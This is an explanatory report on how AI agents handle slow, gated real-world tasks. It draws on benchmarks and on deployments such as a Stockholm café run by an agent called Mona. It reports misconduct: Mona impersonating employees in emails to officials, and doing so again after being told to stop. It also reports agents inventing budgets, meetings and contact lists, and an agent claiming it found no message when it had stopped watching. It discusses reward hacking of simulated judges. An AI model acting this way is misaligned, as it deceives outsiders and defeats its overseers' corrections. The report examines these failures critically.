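| Resume correctly | It corrects an old version of the plans and files that |

Ordinary software can handle part of waiting and following up. A calendar reminder works as well after six weeks as after an hour, and costs almost nothing. So an agent that handles waiting badly may have a weak model or just poor tools.

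### Knowing how much time has passed

Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as debugging a program or summarising a text, and then timed them. The two OpenAI models overestimated, with median estimates of 6.1 times the real duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for the older GPT-4o. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, underestimated, with medians of 0.55 and 0.78 times. The OpenAI models tended to give longer estimates for longer tasks, while the open models' estimates had no significant relationship to the real times.

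The models were also poor at predicting which of two tasks would take longer. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, their accuracy was 46% to 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. In 11 of those pairs, the task that sounded harder was quicker, and GPT-5 got only two of those 11 right. It seems to have based its predictions on how hard the tasks sounded, though 11 pairs is a small sample and the other three models scored close to chance.

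Time estimates weren't much more accurate after the task was finished. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for work that had taken eight seconds. On a set of only six longer jobs with tools, such as building a web page or refactoring old code, it sometimes estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes.

The models lacked most of the information they needed to answer. Garikaparthi points out that the same 200 tokens of code (a token is a word or part of one) might take four seconds on a data-centre chip, eight through an online service and 20 on a home computer. The models had no clock and no information in their prompts about which of these they were running on.

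For gated work, these errors matter less than they appear to. If an agent expects to spend three minutes on a form and spends 30 seconds, the café doesn't open any later. The agent mainly needs to know how long ago it wrote to the landlord, which it can work out from the date of its message if its developer gives it today's date. It should also have some idea of how long landlords usually take to reply. An agent can often look up an office's published response times, and models learn from their training text how long things take people, although Garikaparthi argues that models have no grounding for predicting other people's response times.

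An agent can know the date and still fail to act on it. If it last checked the permit three weeks ago, it should check again before telling the owner that the city hasn't decided. *Your LLM agents are temporally blind* (Cheng et al., 2026) studies this kind of mistake by comparing agents' decisions about when to use a tool with people's sense of elapsed time.

### Watching for an event

*SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether agents can wait. Researchers from Microsoft and the University of Florida built ten imitation websites, including ones for email, job adverts, share trading and music. Each site plays back a scripted series of events, and the agent has to watch for a particular one. A task normally lasts ten minutes, and the event comes at a random point during that time.

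Of the 100 tasks, 38 only require the agent to watch for an event and report it, such as a share price reaching $520. Another 42 also require action, such as opening each new job advert to see whether it asks for Python, and applying if it does. In the other 20, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching when time runs out. These 20 discourage agents from simply announcing the event just before the end.

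The researchers gave each model two ways to wait. With a *timed sleep*, the agent pauses for a set number of seconds, then checks again. With a *condition wait*, the agent describes what it is waiting for, such as a new email, and a simple program compares the page's text once a second with an earlier copy. When the text changes, the program prompts the model to judge whether the condition has been met.

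| Model and way of waiting | All tasks | Watch and report | Action needed | Event never happens | Median cost | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, condition | 75% | 92% | 50% | 95% | $0.23 | 52 seconds |
| GPT-5.4, timed sleep | 68% | 76% | 60% | 70% | $1.17 | 42 seconds |
| GPT-4o, condition | 48% | 63% | 12% | 95% | $0.13 | 23 seconds |
| GPT-4o, timed sleep | 46% | 53% | 14% | 100% | $0.29 | 49 seconds |
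| Qwen 3.5 9B, condition | 48% | 50% | 24% | 95% | $0.01 | 60 seconds |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, timed sleep | 49% | 39% | 36% | 95% | $0.02 | 124 seconds |

GPT-4o scored 100% on tasks where the event never happens, but so would an agent that did nothing. On tasks that need action, it scored 14%. GPT-5.4 was much better at noticing events and acting on them, but with timed sleeps it stopped watching too soon on six of the 20 tasks without an event. In some runs, the user had asked to be told when a message came, and the agent reported that it had looked and hadn't found one, instead of continuing to watch for it.

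With the condition wait, GPT-5.4 failed only one of those 20 tasks. It also completed six more of the watch-and-report tasks, but four fewer of the tasks that needed action. The drop may have occurred because the program compares only the text of the open page, and some events were hidden until the agent opened a conversation or an advert. A permit portal could cause the same problem if its front page showed "under review" for weeks while a question from the city was under a "documents" tab.

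Timed sleeps cost more because the agents often paused for only five or ten seconds, or not at all. GPT-5.4 typically took about 20 steps per task with timed sleeps, compared with six when it waited on a condition. Each step also adds to the record that the model has to read before it acts again.

### From 40 minutes to a month

Maldaner and colleagues then slowed the events down so that tasks could last up to 40 minutes, and ran GPT-5.4 again.

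| GPT-5.4 on tasks of up to 40 minutes | Condition wait | Timed sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 69% | 56% |
| Median cost per task | $0.48 | $4.65 |
| Median reaction time | 55 seconds | 39 seconds |

Most failures with timed sleeps happened because the agent stopped before the event. The cost of a successful run also rose steadily with the length of the wait, and one run cost $31.15. With the condition wait, cost depended much less on the length of the wait, although a few runs were expensive.

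With 100 tasks, the fall from 75% to 69% for the condition wait could easily be due to chance. The 13-point gap between the two ways of waiting is more convincing, and the tenfold difference in cost is too large to dismiss. Both used the same model, so this is good evidence that tools make a big difference to how well an agent waits.

It is weak evidence about how well an agent would wait for a permit. A 30-day wait is 1,080 times as long as a 40-minute one, and would cost about $5,000 if the cost of timed sleeps kept rising in proportion to the wait. Preparing the building permit in the earlier example cost $120.

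An agent waiting a month for a permit could sensibly check once a day rather than every ten seconds. GPT-5.4's steps cost about six cents each in the ten-minute tasks, so a month of daily checks should cost a few dollars. Timing the checks is easier over a month than over 40 minutes, because the owner doesn't mind whether the agent notices the approval within a minute or by the next morning. The agent only needs to choose a suitable interval and stick to it, and its developer could set the interval in advance.

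SentinelBench also doesn't test following up. Its events come at fixed times whatever the agent writes, whereas a reminder might get a landlord to reply. *Gaia2* (Froger and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Meta in which time passes while the agent works, comes closer. One task is to ask colleagues who is ordering a taxi, and to order one if nobody answers within three minutes. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 42%, but failed the time-sensitive tasks, largely because it spent too long reasoning. That delay would hardly matter at a gate that takes eight weeks.

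### Remembering and resuming

In 39 of the SentinelBench tasks, the agent has to remember how things stood at the start. For example, to tell the user when three more emails have reached the junk folder, it needs the original number. With the condition wait, GPT-4o completed 23% of these tasks, compared with 50% of those with a fixed target. GPT-5.4 did slightly better on tasks that required remembering a starting point than on those with a fixed target, so it seems to have no special difficulty with this, at least for ten minutes.

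Vending-Bench, which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs published in February 2025, tests an agent's memory over simulated months. The agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It orders stock from suppliers by email and waits several days for deliveries. It can skip to the next day when it has nothing left to do.

The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged about $2,200 in cash and stock at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. In runs like that, the agent treated an order as delivered while it was still on its way, tried to stock the vending machine with goods it didn't have, and never recovered. Other agents forgot orders they had placed. Backlund and Petersson found no clear connection between these failures and when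 the model's working memory filled up, so more memory alone might not have prevented them.

These mistakes could ruin a gated task. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes the espresso machine has arrived may book the builder to connect it. But the models tested are old, and later ones run the simulated business much more profitably, so the results are a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it still does.

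Both SentinelBench and Vending-Bench keep the agent running throughout. During a six-week wait, a developer would probably shut the agent down and restart it when a reply came, perhaps with a newer model. The restarted agent would know only what was in the records. It would need to find out which version of the plans the health department has, what the owner has decided since, and whether another copy of the agent has already replied. A good test of resuming would change some of these facts during the wait and check whether the agent noticed.

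### Five tries at a slow gate

Even an agent that waits perfectly gets fewer chances to correct itself when replies are slow. Suppose it has a 50% chance of success on each independent try. Its chance of succeeding at least once in five tries is 1 − 0.5⁵, or 97%. Those five tries take 25 minutes if a program tests each one in five minutes, but 150 days if an office takes 30 days to answer each one.

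| Tries | Chance of success if tries are independent | Chance if some tasks are beyond the agent | With a five-minute test | At a 30-day gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5 minutes | 30 days |
| 2 | 75% | 58% | 10 minutes | 60 days |
| 3 | 88% | 63% | 15 minutes | 90 days |
| 4 | 94% | 65% | 20 minutes | 120 days |
| 5 | 97% | 66% | 25 minutes | 150 days |

The third column is more realistic. It assumes that the agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on another third and sometimes on the rest, as GPT-5 does near its time horizon. A first try still succeeds half the time overall, but after one failure there is a two-in-three chance that the agent can't do the task at all. A second try then succeeds only 17% of the time unless the agent changes something.

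If a test takes five minutes, the agent can try a different approach, see whether the result improves, and repeat. But if it has to wait 30 days for a decision, it needs to learn as much as possible from each rejection.

Quick tests can also make an agent's software time horizon longer than it would be if only first drafts counted. METR counts a run as a success if the final answer passes, and the agent may have tested and repaired its program many times before then. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success when it can test up to five independent drafts. Each draft then has a 13% chance of being right. If the only available test is the health department's review, the agent's first submission also has a 13% chance of approval.

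Agents can narrow this gap by checking their work before they file it. One copy of the model could draw the kitchen plans while another compares them with the published rules. This should catch a missing sink, but probably not an official's unwritten preference about where the sink goes.

### Why training gets so few examples

Slow replies also make it harder to train a better agent, because in reinforcement learning the developer has to score one round of attempts and adjust the model before starting the next.

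Suppose a training run needs 500 rounds of 1,000 attempts each. These numbers are invented, and real training runs vary a lot. If all the attempts in a round happen at once and scoring takes five minutes, scoring adds less than two days to the whole run. If scoring takes 30 days, it adds 41 years.

There are also too few real decisions to learn from. The City of Fairfax's figures for fitting out commercial premises covered ten permits issued in 180 days. At that pace, the city would take about 49 years to issue as many permits as there are attempts in one round. An AI developer could hardly send the city hundreds of practice applications for cafés it doesn't intend to open.

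A company whose agents file 1,000 real applications a month would soon have many decisions to learn from if its customers agreed to pool their results. But if each decision took 30 days, the company would get only about 12 rounds of learning a year, because it would have to wait for one set of decisions before filing the next set to test what the model had learned. Old permit files could add examples, though they show what happened to applications that people wrote, not to the different ones an agent might try.

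Fast scoring may be one reason AI has improved quickly at software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to check.

An agent may not need 500,000 permit applications to become competent at them. Reading regulations, writing clearly and checking drawings are useful in many kinds of work, and a model can practise them where feedback is quick. People also learn to get permits after a modest number of cases, with help from colleagues and published guidance. The shortage of examples matters most for what an agent can learn only from the counterparty, such as how a particular office interprets a vague rule.

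### Simulated offices and compressed time

Developers can give agents more practice by simulating the people and institutions they deal with. In Vending-Bench, a language model writes the suppliers' replies, a formula determines how much customers buy, and a delivery that takes days in the simulation arrives within minutes of real time. An agent can therefore go through months of orders in a few hours.

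Simulating a long wait in a short time is less artificial for an AI agent than for a person. Somebody who waits six weeks for a permit gets bored, forgets details and takes on other work. If a developer shuts an agent down during the wait, it processes nothing between the application and the answer, so a simulated wait can have the same effect on it as a real one. The simulation still has to supply the right dates and change whatever would have changed during a real wait, such as the rent, the rules or what the owner wants.

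Making the counterparty realistic is harder. If the simulated permit office approves every form that has no blanks, an agent can learn to fill the blanks with plausible nonsense. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because it strengthens any behavior that scores well. A simulator that wrongly approves 5% of bad applications may be accurate enough for a quick test, but a model trained against it for long enough could learn to submit mostly the kinds of bad applications it approves.

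Using a stronger AI as the judge might not solve the problem. The Russian news article *ИИ уже обгоняет программистов. Но есть одна проблема, которую не решить кодом* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment in which models tended to overrate solutions from systems at or above their own level. A judge with that bias would become less useful once the agent it was training reached its level.

DoubleAgents, a research system that Tao Long and colleagues described in 2025, helps a person coordinate other people by email, for instance to schedule speakers for a seminar. Simulated respondents answer first, so the user can see what the agent would send, correct it and set rules before it writes to real people. Ten participants in a two-day laboratory study were reluctant to delegate at first but relied on the agent more as they practised.

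Simulating respondents is a sensible way to find obvious mistakes before they reach a landlord. But the study mainly shows that users became more willing to trust the agent, and simulated replies can't establish whether that trust was justified. Real speakers may ignore the email, agree and then cancel, or reply to a different message. A simulator includes these complications only if its designers thought of them or it learned them from real correspondence.

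*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, describes a common argument that substitutes such as AI judges, human ratings and simulated research worlds won't be enough for "research taste", the ability to choose promising ideas. According to this argument, even peer reviewers often can't tell how important an idea is, and it becomes clear only with time.

The argument is weaker for permits. An office gives a definite answer within weeks or months, and an AI developer can use those answers to correct the simulator. A hundred real decisions are far too few to train a model from scratch, but they are enough to estimate the approval rate to within about ten percentage points. If the simulated office approved 80% of similar applications and the real one approved 55%, the developer would soon know that something was wrong. Choosing what kind of café to open and where is closer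 to research taste, because the owner may not know for years whether the choice was good.

### Tasks that depend on judgment

Slow answers and unclear answers cause different problems. A building permit takes weeks, but everybody can tell whether the city issued it. Two readers can each score a philosophical argument within minutes and may still disagree. The judgment tasks in METR's November 2026 update mostly involve unclear answers, so they are only indirect evidence about tasks that wait for institutions or other people.

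Kinniment and colleagues got no useful evaluation designs from the models. However, Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The bar must be lower than what METR's staff would want to use, because the two findings would otherwise be hard to reconcile.

The models' weakness at scoring philosophical arguments also matters for training, because a model that can't reliably recognise a good argument is a poor substitute for a human judge.

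Neither result gives a growth rate to compare with METR's software trend. Moving from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year could be a large or small improvement, depending on how far apart those grades are. Unlike most permit applications, an evaluation design has to be original as well as useful. The café's agent would need this kind of judgment more to decide which premises to pursue than to fill in the forms.

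METR has also used judgment tasks to assess individual models. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) ran Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation test. But it had access to the model for only ten business days and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on background information about earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee.

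Matt Putz, a contributor to the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators also get slow feedback. A program can score a thousand coding attempts overnight, but a researcher has to read each evaluation design and judge whether it would be useful.

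## What happened when agents dealt with real permit offices, suppliers and venues

Andon Labs, which built the simulated vending machine, also gives agents real businesses to run. In spring 2026 it put an agent called Mona in charge of opening and running a café in Stockholm. Brooks (2026), in *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe*, reported for the Associated Press that Mona's short instructions were to run the café at a profit, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details, and ask for new tools if necessary. Mona ran on Google's Gemini at first and on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June. It manages the human baristas through Slack, a workplace chat service.

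Andon Café had to get through several of the same gates as the invented café.

| Gate | What Mona did | What came back | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | Read it and listed the tasks it created | The landlord had already agreed | Andon Labs signed it |
| Food registration | Applied | Approval | No help reported |
| Outdoor seating permit | Applied through a police website | A request for revision, then approval | No help reported |
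| Electricity and internet | Arranged the contracts | Service | No help reported |
| Suppliers | Opened accounts and placed orders | Goods, often too many or too late | Baristas took in the deliveries |
| Hiring | Advertised, interviewed and chose | About 30 applicants for one job | Andon Labs became the legal employer |

Press reports don't give the wait at any single gate, but a few dates set upper limits. Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes a screen in the café that tracks Mona's money from 15 March, and Business Today (2026) dates the opening to 18 April. If Mona started work in mid-March, everything it needed before opening took at most 34 days. It had the outdoor seating permit by 4 May, when Andon Labs published its own account, so the permit took at most 50 days, including the revision. The invented café's seven waits added up to 29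 weeks, but Mona started with a signed lease and, given how soon the café opened, probably needed no major building work.

### The lease and the permits

PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which summarises the company's account, describes how Mona handled the lease by listing tasks in order of priority. The critical ones included registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and paying a $13,000 deposit by the deadline. This is useful work, because a new owner could easily overlook one of these tasks. But the landlord had already accepted a tenant, a company with staff and money, so the café doesn't show whether an agent could win a lease against two other good applicants.

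Brooks reports that Mona also got permission to handle food and arranged electricity and internet. An electricity company gains a customer by approving an application, so a correctly completed form is usually enough.

The outdoor seating permit was harder to get. *5th May 2026* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of the application. The police website accepted applications without BankID, the electronic identification that people in Sweden use for banking and many public services. Mona submitted a sketch it had generated itself, although it had never seen the street outside the café. The police returned the application for revision, but Mona eventually got the permit.

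Many human applicants also need a second try, as the building permit figures from Fairfax and New Zealand showed. But building work is more complicated than putting tables on a pavement, so Mona may have done worse than a typical café owner. It's hard to tell without a human applicant for comparison. Two permits are also too few to estimate a success rate, since an agent with a 50% chance on each would get both a quarter of the time.

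The problem with the sketch is more informative than the number of times Mona had to file. A café owner would have gone outside and looked at the pavement. Mona apparently filed a sketch based on a guess, although it could have asked somebody for a photograph.

Mona was also lucky that the police didn't ask for BankID. A BankID identifies a particular person, so an agent can't use a service that requires one unless somebody logs in for it. In its terms for outdoor seating, the City of Stockholm (2021) also describes the permit as personal. The certificate and the details of a responsible organiser have to be on the premises, and anyone who buys the business has to apply for a new permit. An agent could fill in the whole form, but a person or company still has to hold the permit and be responsible for what happens on the pavement.

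In the most worrying report, PYMNTS says Mona emailed Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a person faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, Mona did it again in a different employee's name. This is a second-hand summary, and the company's own wording may have been more qualified.

If the report is accurate, the prospect of a slow reply gave the agent a motive to deceive that self-contained tasks can't create. The correction may have failed because Mona interpreted the instruction too narrowly, as a ban on using one person's name, or because it lost the instruction from its memory. An overseer would want to know which, because a permanent written rule would probably fix the memory problem but not necessarily the misinterpretation.

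### Suppliers and deadlines

Besides having to wait for officials, Mona often ordered too late from suppliers. Bakeries set a daily deadline for orders, and when Mona missed it, the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. PYMNTS reports that Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and then placed expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service. One delivery came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in for it on his day off. Nextgov/FCW, probably describing the same delivery, reports that the driver had no key or door code and nowhere to leave the boxes.

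A calendar reminder could have prevented most of the missed deadlines. Choosing sensible quantities was harder. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. When it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, the baristas explained that they would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because the fresh ones for the sandwiches kept spoiling. It also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves for a tiny café. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

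No supplier seems to have stopped any of these orders. The police checked Mona's sketch because checking is their job, but a wholesaler has every reason to fill an order for 6,000 napkins. This weakens the argument that gates make long projects safer to divide into pieces, because they do so only where the counterparty looks for the kind of mistake the agent makes.

Mona also placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told Brooks that the ordering problems were probably due to the limited context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. She said Mona forgets old orders when they drop out of the window. That is plausible, although Andon Labs had found no clear link between such mistakes and a full context window in its vending machine simulation. An easy test would be to make Mona read a list of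 open orders before placing a new one.

When Mona noticed a mistake, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objects that these experiments take up the time of people who never agreed to participate. He wants a person to approve actions that affect outsiders.

### Hiring

Mona handled hiring better. Within days of receiving the lease, it had advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, stating in the first line that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people, some with doctorates, applied for the job that Kajetan Grzelczak got. Mona chose him for his four years of experience making coffee, interviewed him on a voice call, and hired him as one of two baristas. He later told Farrant that Mona was "surprisingly a good boss" (Farrant, *Would you take orders from a chatbot?*).

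Hiring is easier for an agent than getting a licence, because applicants have a good reason to accept a job. Their contracts were also with Andon Labs, which formally employs everyone who works in the café. An agent without a company behind it could have run the same interviews but would have had no contract to offer.

Managing the staff afterwards went less well. Mona booked an event for 150 people and didn't tell the baristas. It also often messages them outside working hours, which Brooks notes is frowned upon in Sweden.

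### Open, but losing money

Mona got the café open, but the business has done badly.

| Date | Result |
|---|---|
| First two weeks | Sales of 44,000 kronor, about $4,700 |
| 11 May | Total sales above $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left |
| June | 18,486 kronor left from a starting stake of 300,000 |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days |

By the June figures, Mona had lost 93.8% of its money in under three months. Brooks gives the original budget as a little over $21,000, while Nextgov/FCW converts the 300,000 kronor to about $28,000. Andon Labs may have added money in the meantime. Much of the early spending went on setup costs that any new café would have had.

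The fall in sales, from about $330 a day in the first two weeks to about $115 a day over the next nine days, is harder to excuse. A lot of the early sales also came from novelty. One customer paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. If the first two weeks' total includes both deals, they made up 27% of it.

*Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November, Mona's computing costs matched or exceeded the day's revenue on many days. Ten coffees at the bulk customer's price of $3.17 bring in only $32, and a human manager would cost several times that a day, so the main problem is a lack of customers rather than the cost of the agent.

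Andon Labs describes the café as a controlled experiment in how agents fail, not a commercial venture. This makes the results hard to interpret. A commercial owner would presumably have added an order list and a deadline reminder after the first bad week, so the café may make agents look worse than they would with ordinary software. But Andon Labs also supplied the lease, the money and the legal employer, and one of its staff lives nearby and occasionally helps with technical problems. This help makes Mona look more independent than it is. Publicity also brought in customers and business offers that an ordinary new café wouldn't get.

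### A San Francisco shop and Project Vend

Andon Labs divided the work in much the same way at a shop it opened in San Francisco. According to Blooloop's *Andon Market*, the company signed a three-year lease and left the rest to an agent called Luna. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay.

*On Running a Real Business*, a post on Andon Market's website in the voice of the shop's agent, Luna, lists a week of dealings with suppliers and artists. These included orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and deals to sell art on consignment. Luna refers broken tools, missing capabilities and uncertainty about strategy to "the Board". This is sensible, but it means the shop's successes don't show how Luna would manage without anyone to ask.

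In August, Luna, an AI store manager, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote, and that someone had to remind it before the dismissal.

In an earlier experiment, Project Vend, Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small office shop with help from Andon Labs. PC Gamer's *Google AI bot put in charge of Swedish coffee shop* reports that the agent sold goods at a loss and invented people and meetings. Inventing a meeting is particularly damaging in tasks that wait on other people, because an agent that wrongly believes it has an agreement may stop waiting for the real one.

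The people an agent deals with can also take advantage of it. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes a vending machine trial in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, where people quickly manipulated the agent in charge. A supplier or landlord with money at stake would have at least as much reason to manipulate an agent.

### Two events, a year apart

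The AI Village, a project of AI Digest, gives several agents their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. Its agents have organised two events in San Francisco, and these come closer to a comparison between older and newer models.

| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main models | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.6 |
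| Preparation | 26 days | 5 days |
| Venue | A public park | A hired hall |
| Expected guests | Goal of 100 | More than 70 replies saying yes |
| Actual guests | 23 | 15 |

The 2025 agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people. They ran for two hours a day over the 26 days, so they had at most 52 hours. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes a long and mostly unsuccessful search for a venue. One venue asked for $7,500, but the agents had no money, although o3 had made up a budget. A public library in Oakland didn't answer their emails, and they wanted to phone it but couldn't speak. A visitor to the chat offered to call for them and pointed out that the library took bookings online. On day 20 the organisers told the agents to give up and choose a park.

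Slow replies were part of the problem, but the agents had also sent only eight emails to venues. If each email had an independent 10% chance of leading to a booking, eight emails would produce at least one booking 57% of the time, and 40 would do so more than 98% of the time. Writing to 40 venues takes an agent very little work, and the agents could have waited for all the replies at the same time.

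The agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that had never existed. o3 had made it up, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. The agents kept searching even though people told them several times that there was no list. Identity checks also got in the way. One invitation page required verification by text message, and most of the agents couldn't pass tests designed to keep out bots.

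In 2026, a person secured the venue on the first day. Larissa Schiavo, who had volunteered as host in 2025, offered the new agents a choice of two halls. They picked the smaller one, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon they had a paid venue, a date and an invitation page. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes* (2026), the agents spent the rest of the week writing the schedule, building interactive web pages for guests, preparing materials for printing and rehearsing their parts. Schiavo did the shopping and printing and tested the equipment in the hall.

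An AI model wrote this account, which carries a warning that it may contain mistakes, so its details are less reliable than the basic dates and numbers. The guest numbers don't show a decline in ability, because the newer agents had five days instead of 26, and people who accept a free invitation online often don't come. The two events also don't show whether newer models are better at finding a venue, because the 2026 agents didn't have to find one.

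### Which failures better models have reduced

Most of the failures in these cases fall into five groups.

| Failure | Examples | Reduced by better models? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong content | The street sketch, the eggs, the invented budget | Probably, for invented facts |
| Poor timing | Missed bakery deadlines, the 5 a.m. delivery | Unclear |
| Lost memory | Repeated orders, Luna's forgotten policy | Partly, at best |
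| No legal standing | Leases, BankID, text-message verification | No |
| Refusal or silence | The $7,500 venue, the library, absent guests | Unclear |

Mona's emails in employees' names don't fit any of these, because they were misconduct. An agent with perfect timing and an excellent memory could still write such emails.

The evidence that agents improved is strongest on avoiding invented facts. In 2025, o3's false claims about a budget, a phone and a contact list misled the whole group. AI Digest describes nothing comparable in 2026, and the newer agents caught several errors. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed a wrong street number before it went on the flyers. Claude Fable 5 reviewed the event materials from the point of view of an imaginary shy guest and found an activity that would have left people stuck, which the group fixed the same day.

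The newer models still had trouble with things they couldn't see properly. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another a piece of cloth or a strap, and a third a blank white rectangle. Mona made a similar mistake, for a more serious audience, when it sketched a street it hadn't seen. Better vision would help with the coat hanger, but Mona had no picture of the street and needed to recognise that.

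Timing is harder to judge. At the 2026 event, Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to answer its first cue because it was reorganising its memory, and Kimi K2.6 went silent during a live conversation. A minute's delay doesn't matter to a permit office. The café's missed deadlines matter more, but it's hard to tell whether they became rarer after Andon Labs changed models, because the reports don't link most of the mistakes to a particular model. Grzelczak told Nextgov/FCW that Mona now checked the stock down to the box, yet on the day of the interview there were no cinnamon buns and most of the menu was unavailable. This doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 was worse at ordering, since buying very little could be sensible with only 18,486 kronor left.

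Memory failures continued well into 2026, as Luna's forgotten policy shows. The 2026 event agents coped better over five days. Schiavo asked them to keep all current plans in one document, which helped, so some of the improvement may have come from better records.

The 2025 agents spent 20 days without securing a venue, while Schiavo's offer and signature secured one in an afternoon. The models had improved a lot in between, but a better model still has no right to sign a lease, so having somebody with money and legal standing probably made more difference to getting the venue than the change of models did.

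Better models could reduce some refusals by writing to more venues and following up sooner, but other refusals have nothing to do with the agent's work. Shortly before the 2026 event, Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 because of a US export control directive, so the agent that had tested the guests' activities couldn't attend.

Giving a person the same job would help separate the agents' weaknesses from the difficulty of the work. For its next café, Andon Labs could give someone the same budget and instructions and limit them to email, phone and a web browser. If the police sent back that person's sketch too, the cause would probably be the lack of a photograph.

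## Whether institutions will answer faster or clog up

The forecasts so far have assumed that offices will keep taking as long as they do now, but waits could get shorter or longer. A building department may decide sooner if it uses AI, but applicants who use AI may send it more applications than it can handle.

A simple queue shows how much difference each could make. Suppose an office can handle *m* cases a day and *a* new ones arrive, with some random variation in both. If *a* is less than *m*, the average time a case spends at the office is

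$$\text{average time} = \frac{1}{m-a}$$

| Cases arriving a day | Cases the office can handle a day | Average time at the office | Average number of cases there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.05 days | 4 |
| 95 | 100 | 0.2 days | 19 |
| 105 | 100 | Keeps growing | Grows by 5 a day |
| 95 | 120 | 0.04 days | 4 |
| 190 | 200 | 0.1 days | 19 |

Going from 80 to 95 cases adds only 19% more work but quadruples the average time, because the office has a quarter as much spare capacity for catching up after a busy morning. These times are short because the office is large. An office that could handle one case a day would take five days on average at 80% of its capacity and 20 days at 95%.

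In the last row, AI has doubled both the applications and the office's capacity, and the average time has halved. So applicants' use of AI clogs an office only if applications outgrow capacity by enough to use up the slack, and an office at 95% has very little.

When an application is sent back and resubmitted, staff have to review it again. Suppose 38 new applications arrive each day and staff send back 60% of everything they review, which leaves them with 95 reviews a day. If better applications reduce that share to 50%, they have 76. With fewer reviews to do, the office returns each one in about a fifth of the time. Each application also needs two reviews instead of two and a half, so its total time at the office falls by a factor of about six. A café owner whose agent files complete plans therefore slightly shortens the wait for everyone else in the queue.

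The formula covers waits caused by a lack of capacity. It doesn't apply to a 30-day notice period or to a landlord holding out for more rent.

### Permit offices that use AI

Most of the evidence for faster answers comes from building and planning permits, and some of it consists only of announcements. In June 2026, for example, the UK government unveiled two AI tools for speeding up planning applications in England (Eichler 2026, *AI tools aimed at modernising planning unveiled*), but a forecaster can't tell from the announcement how much sooner applicants will get a decision.

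The City of Seattle's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report* is much more detailed. CivCheck looks for missing documents and breaches of the building rules, so that applicants can fix them before they file. It uses AI to read the drawings and forms, then applies fixed rules to the results. Seattle tested it in 2025 on applications for small residential buildings, such as townhouses. Staff first check that these applications are complete (intake screening), then several teams check the design (plan review). Each round of corrections takes about a month.

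The test estimated time savings from past projects, and nobody got a permit sooner because of it. For intake, CivCheck's employees ran 29 applications that had already passed through the program, and the city calculated how long they would have taken if the applicants had fixed every error CivCheck found. For plan review, the city adjusted historical data from similar projects.

| | Actual | With the checks in the pilot | With much broader checks |
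|---|---|---|---|
| Median days in intake screening | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Average rounds of intake screening | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Median days in plan review | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Median rounds of correction in plan review | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The city highlights a possible 46-day reduction in intake screening. This figure comes from the last column, which assumes that CivCheck can automate every intake check. CivCheck fell short of that in the pilot. Staff had recorded 90 reasons for rejecting the 29 applications. The pilot's checks covered 55 of those reasons, and CivCheck found 48. The city reports this as 87%, which is the share of the 55 covered reasons, but CivCheck found only 53% of all 90. It also asked for land surveys on four projects where staff had waived them. One of these projects was on a steep site, but all the work was inside an existing basement.

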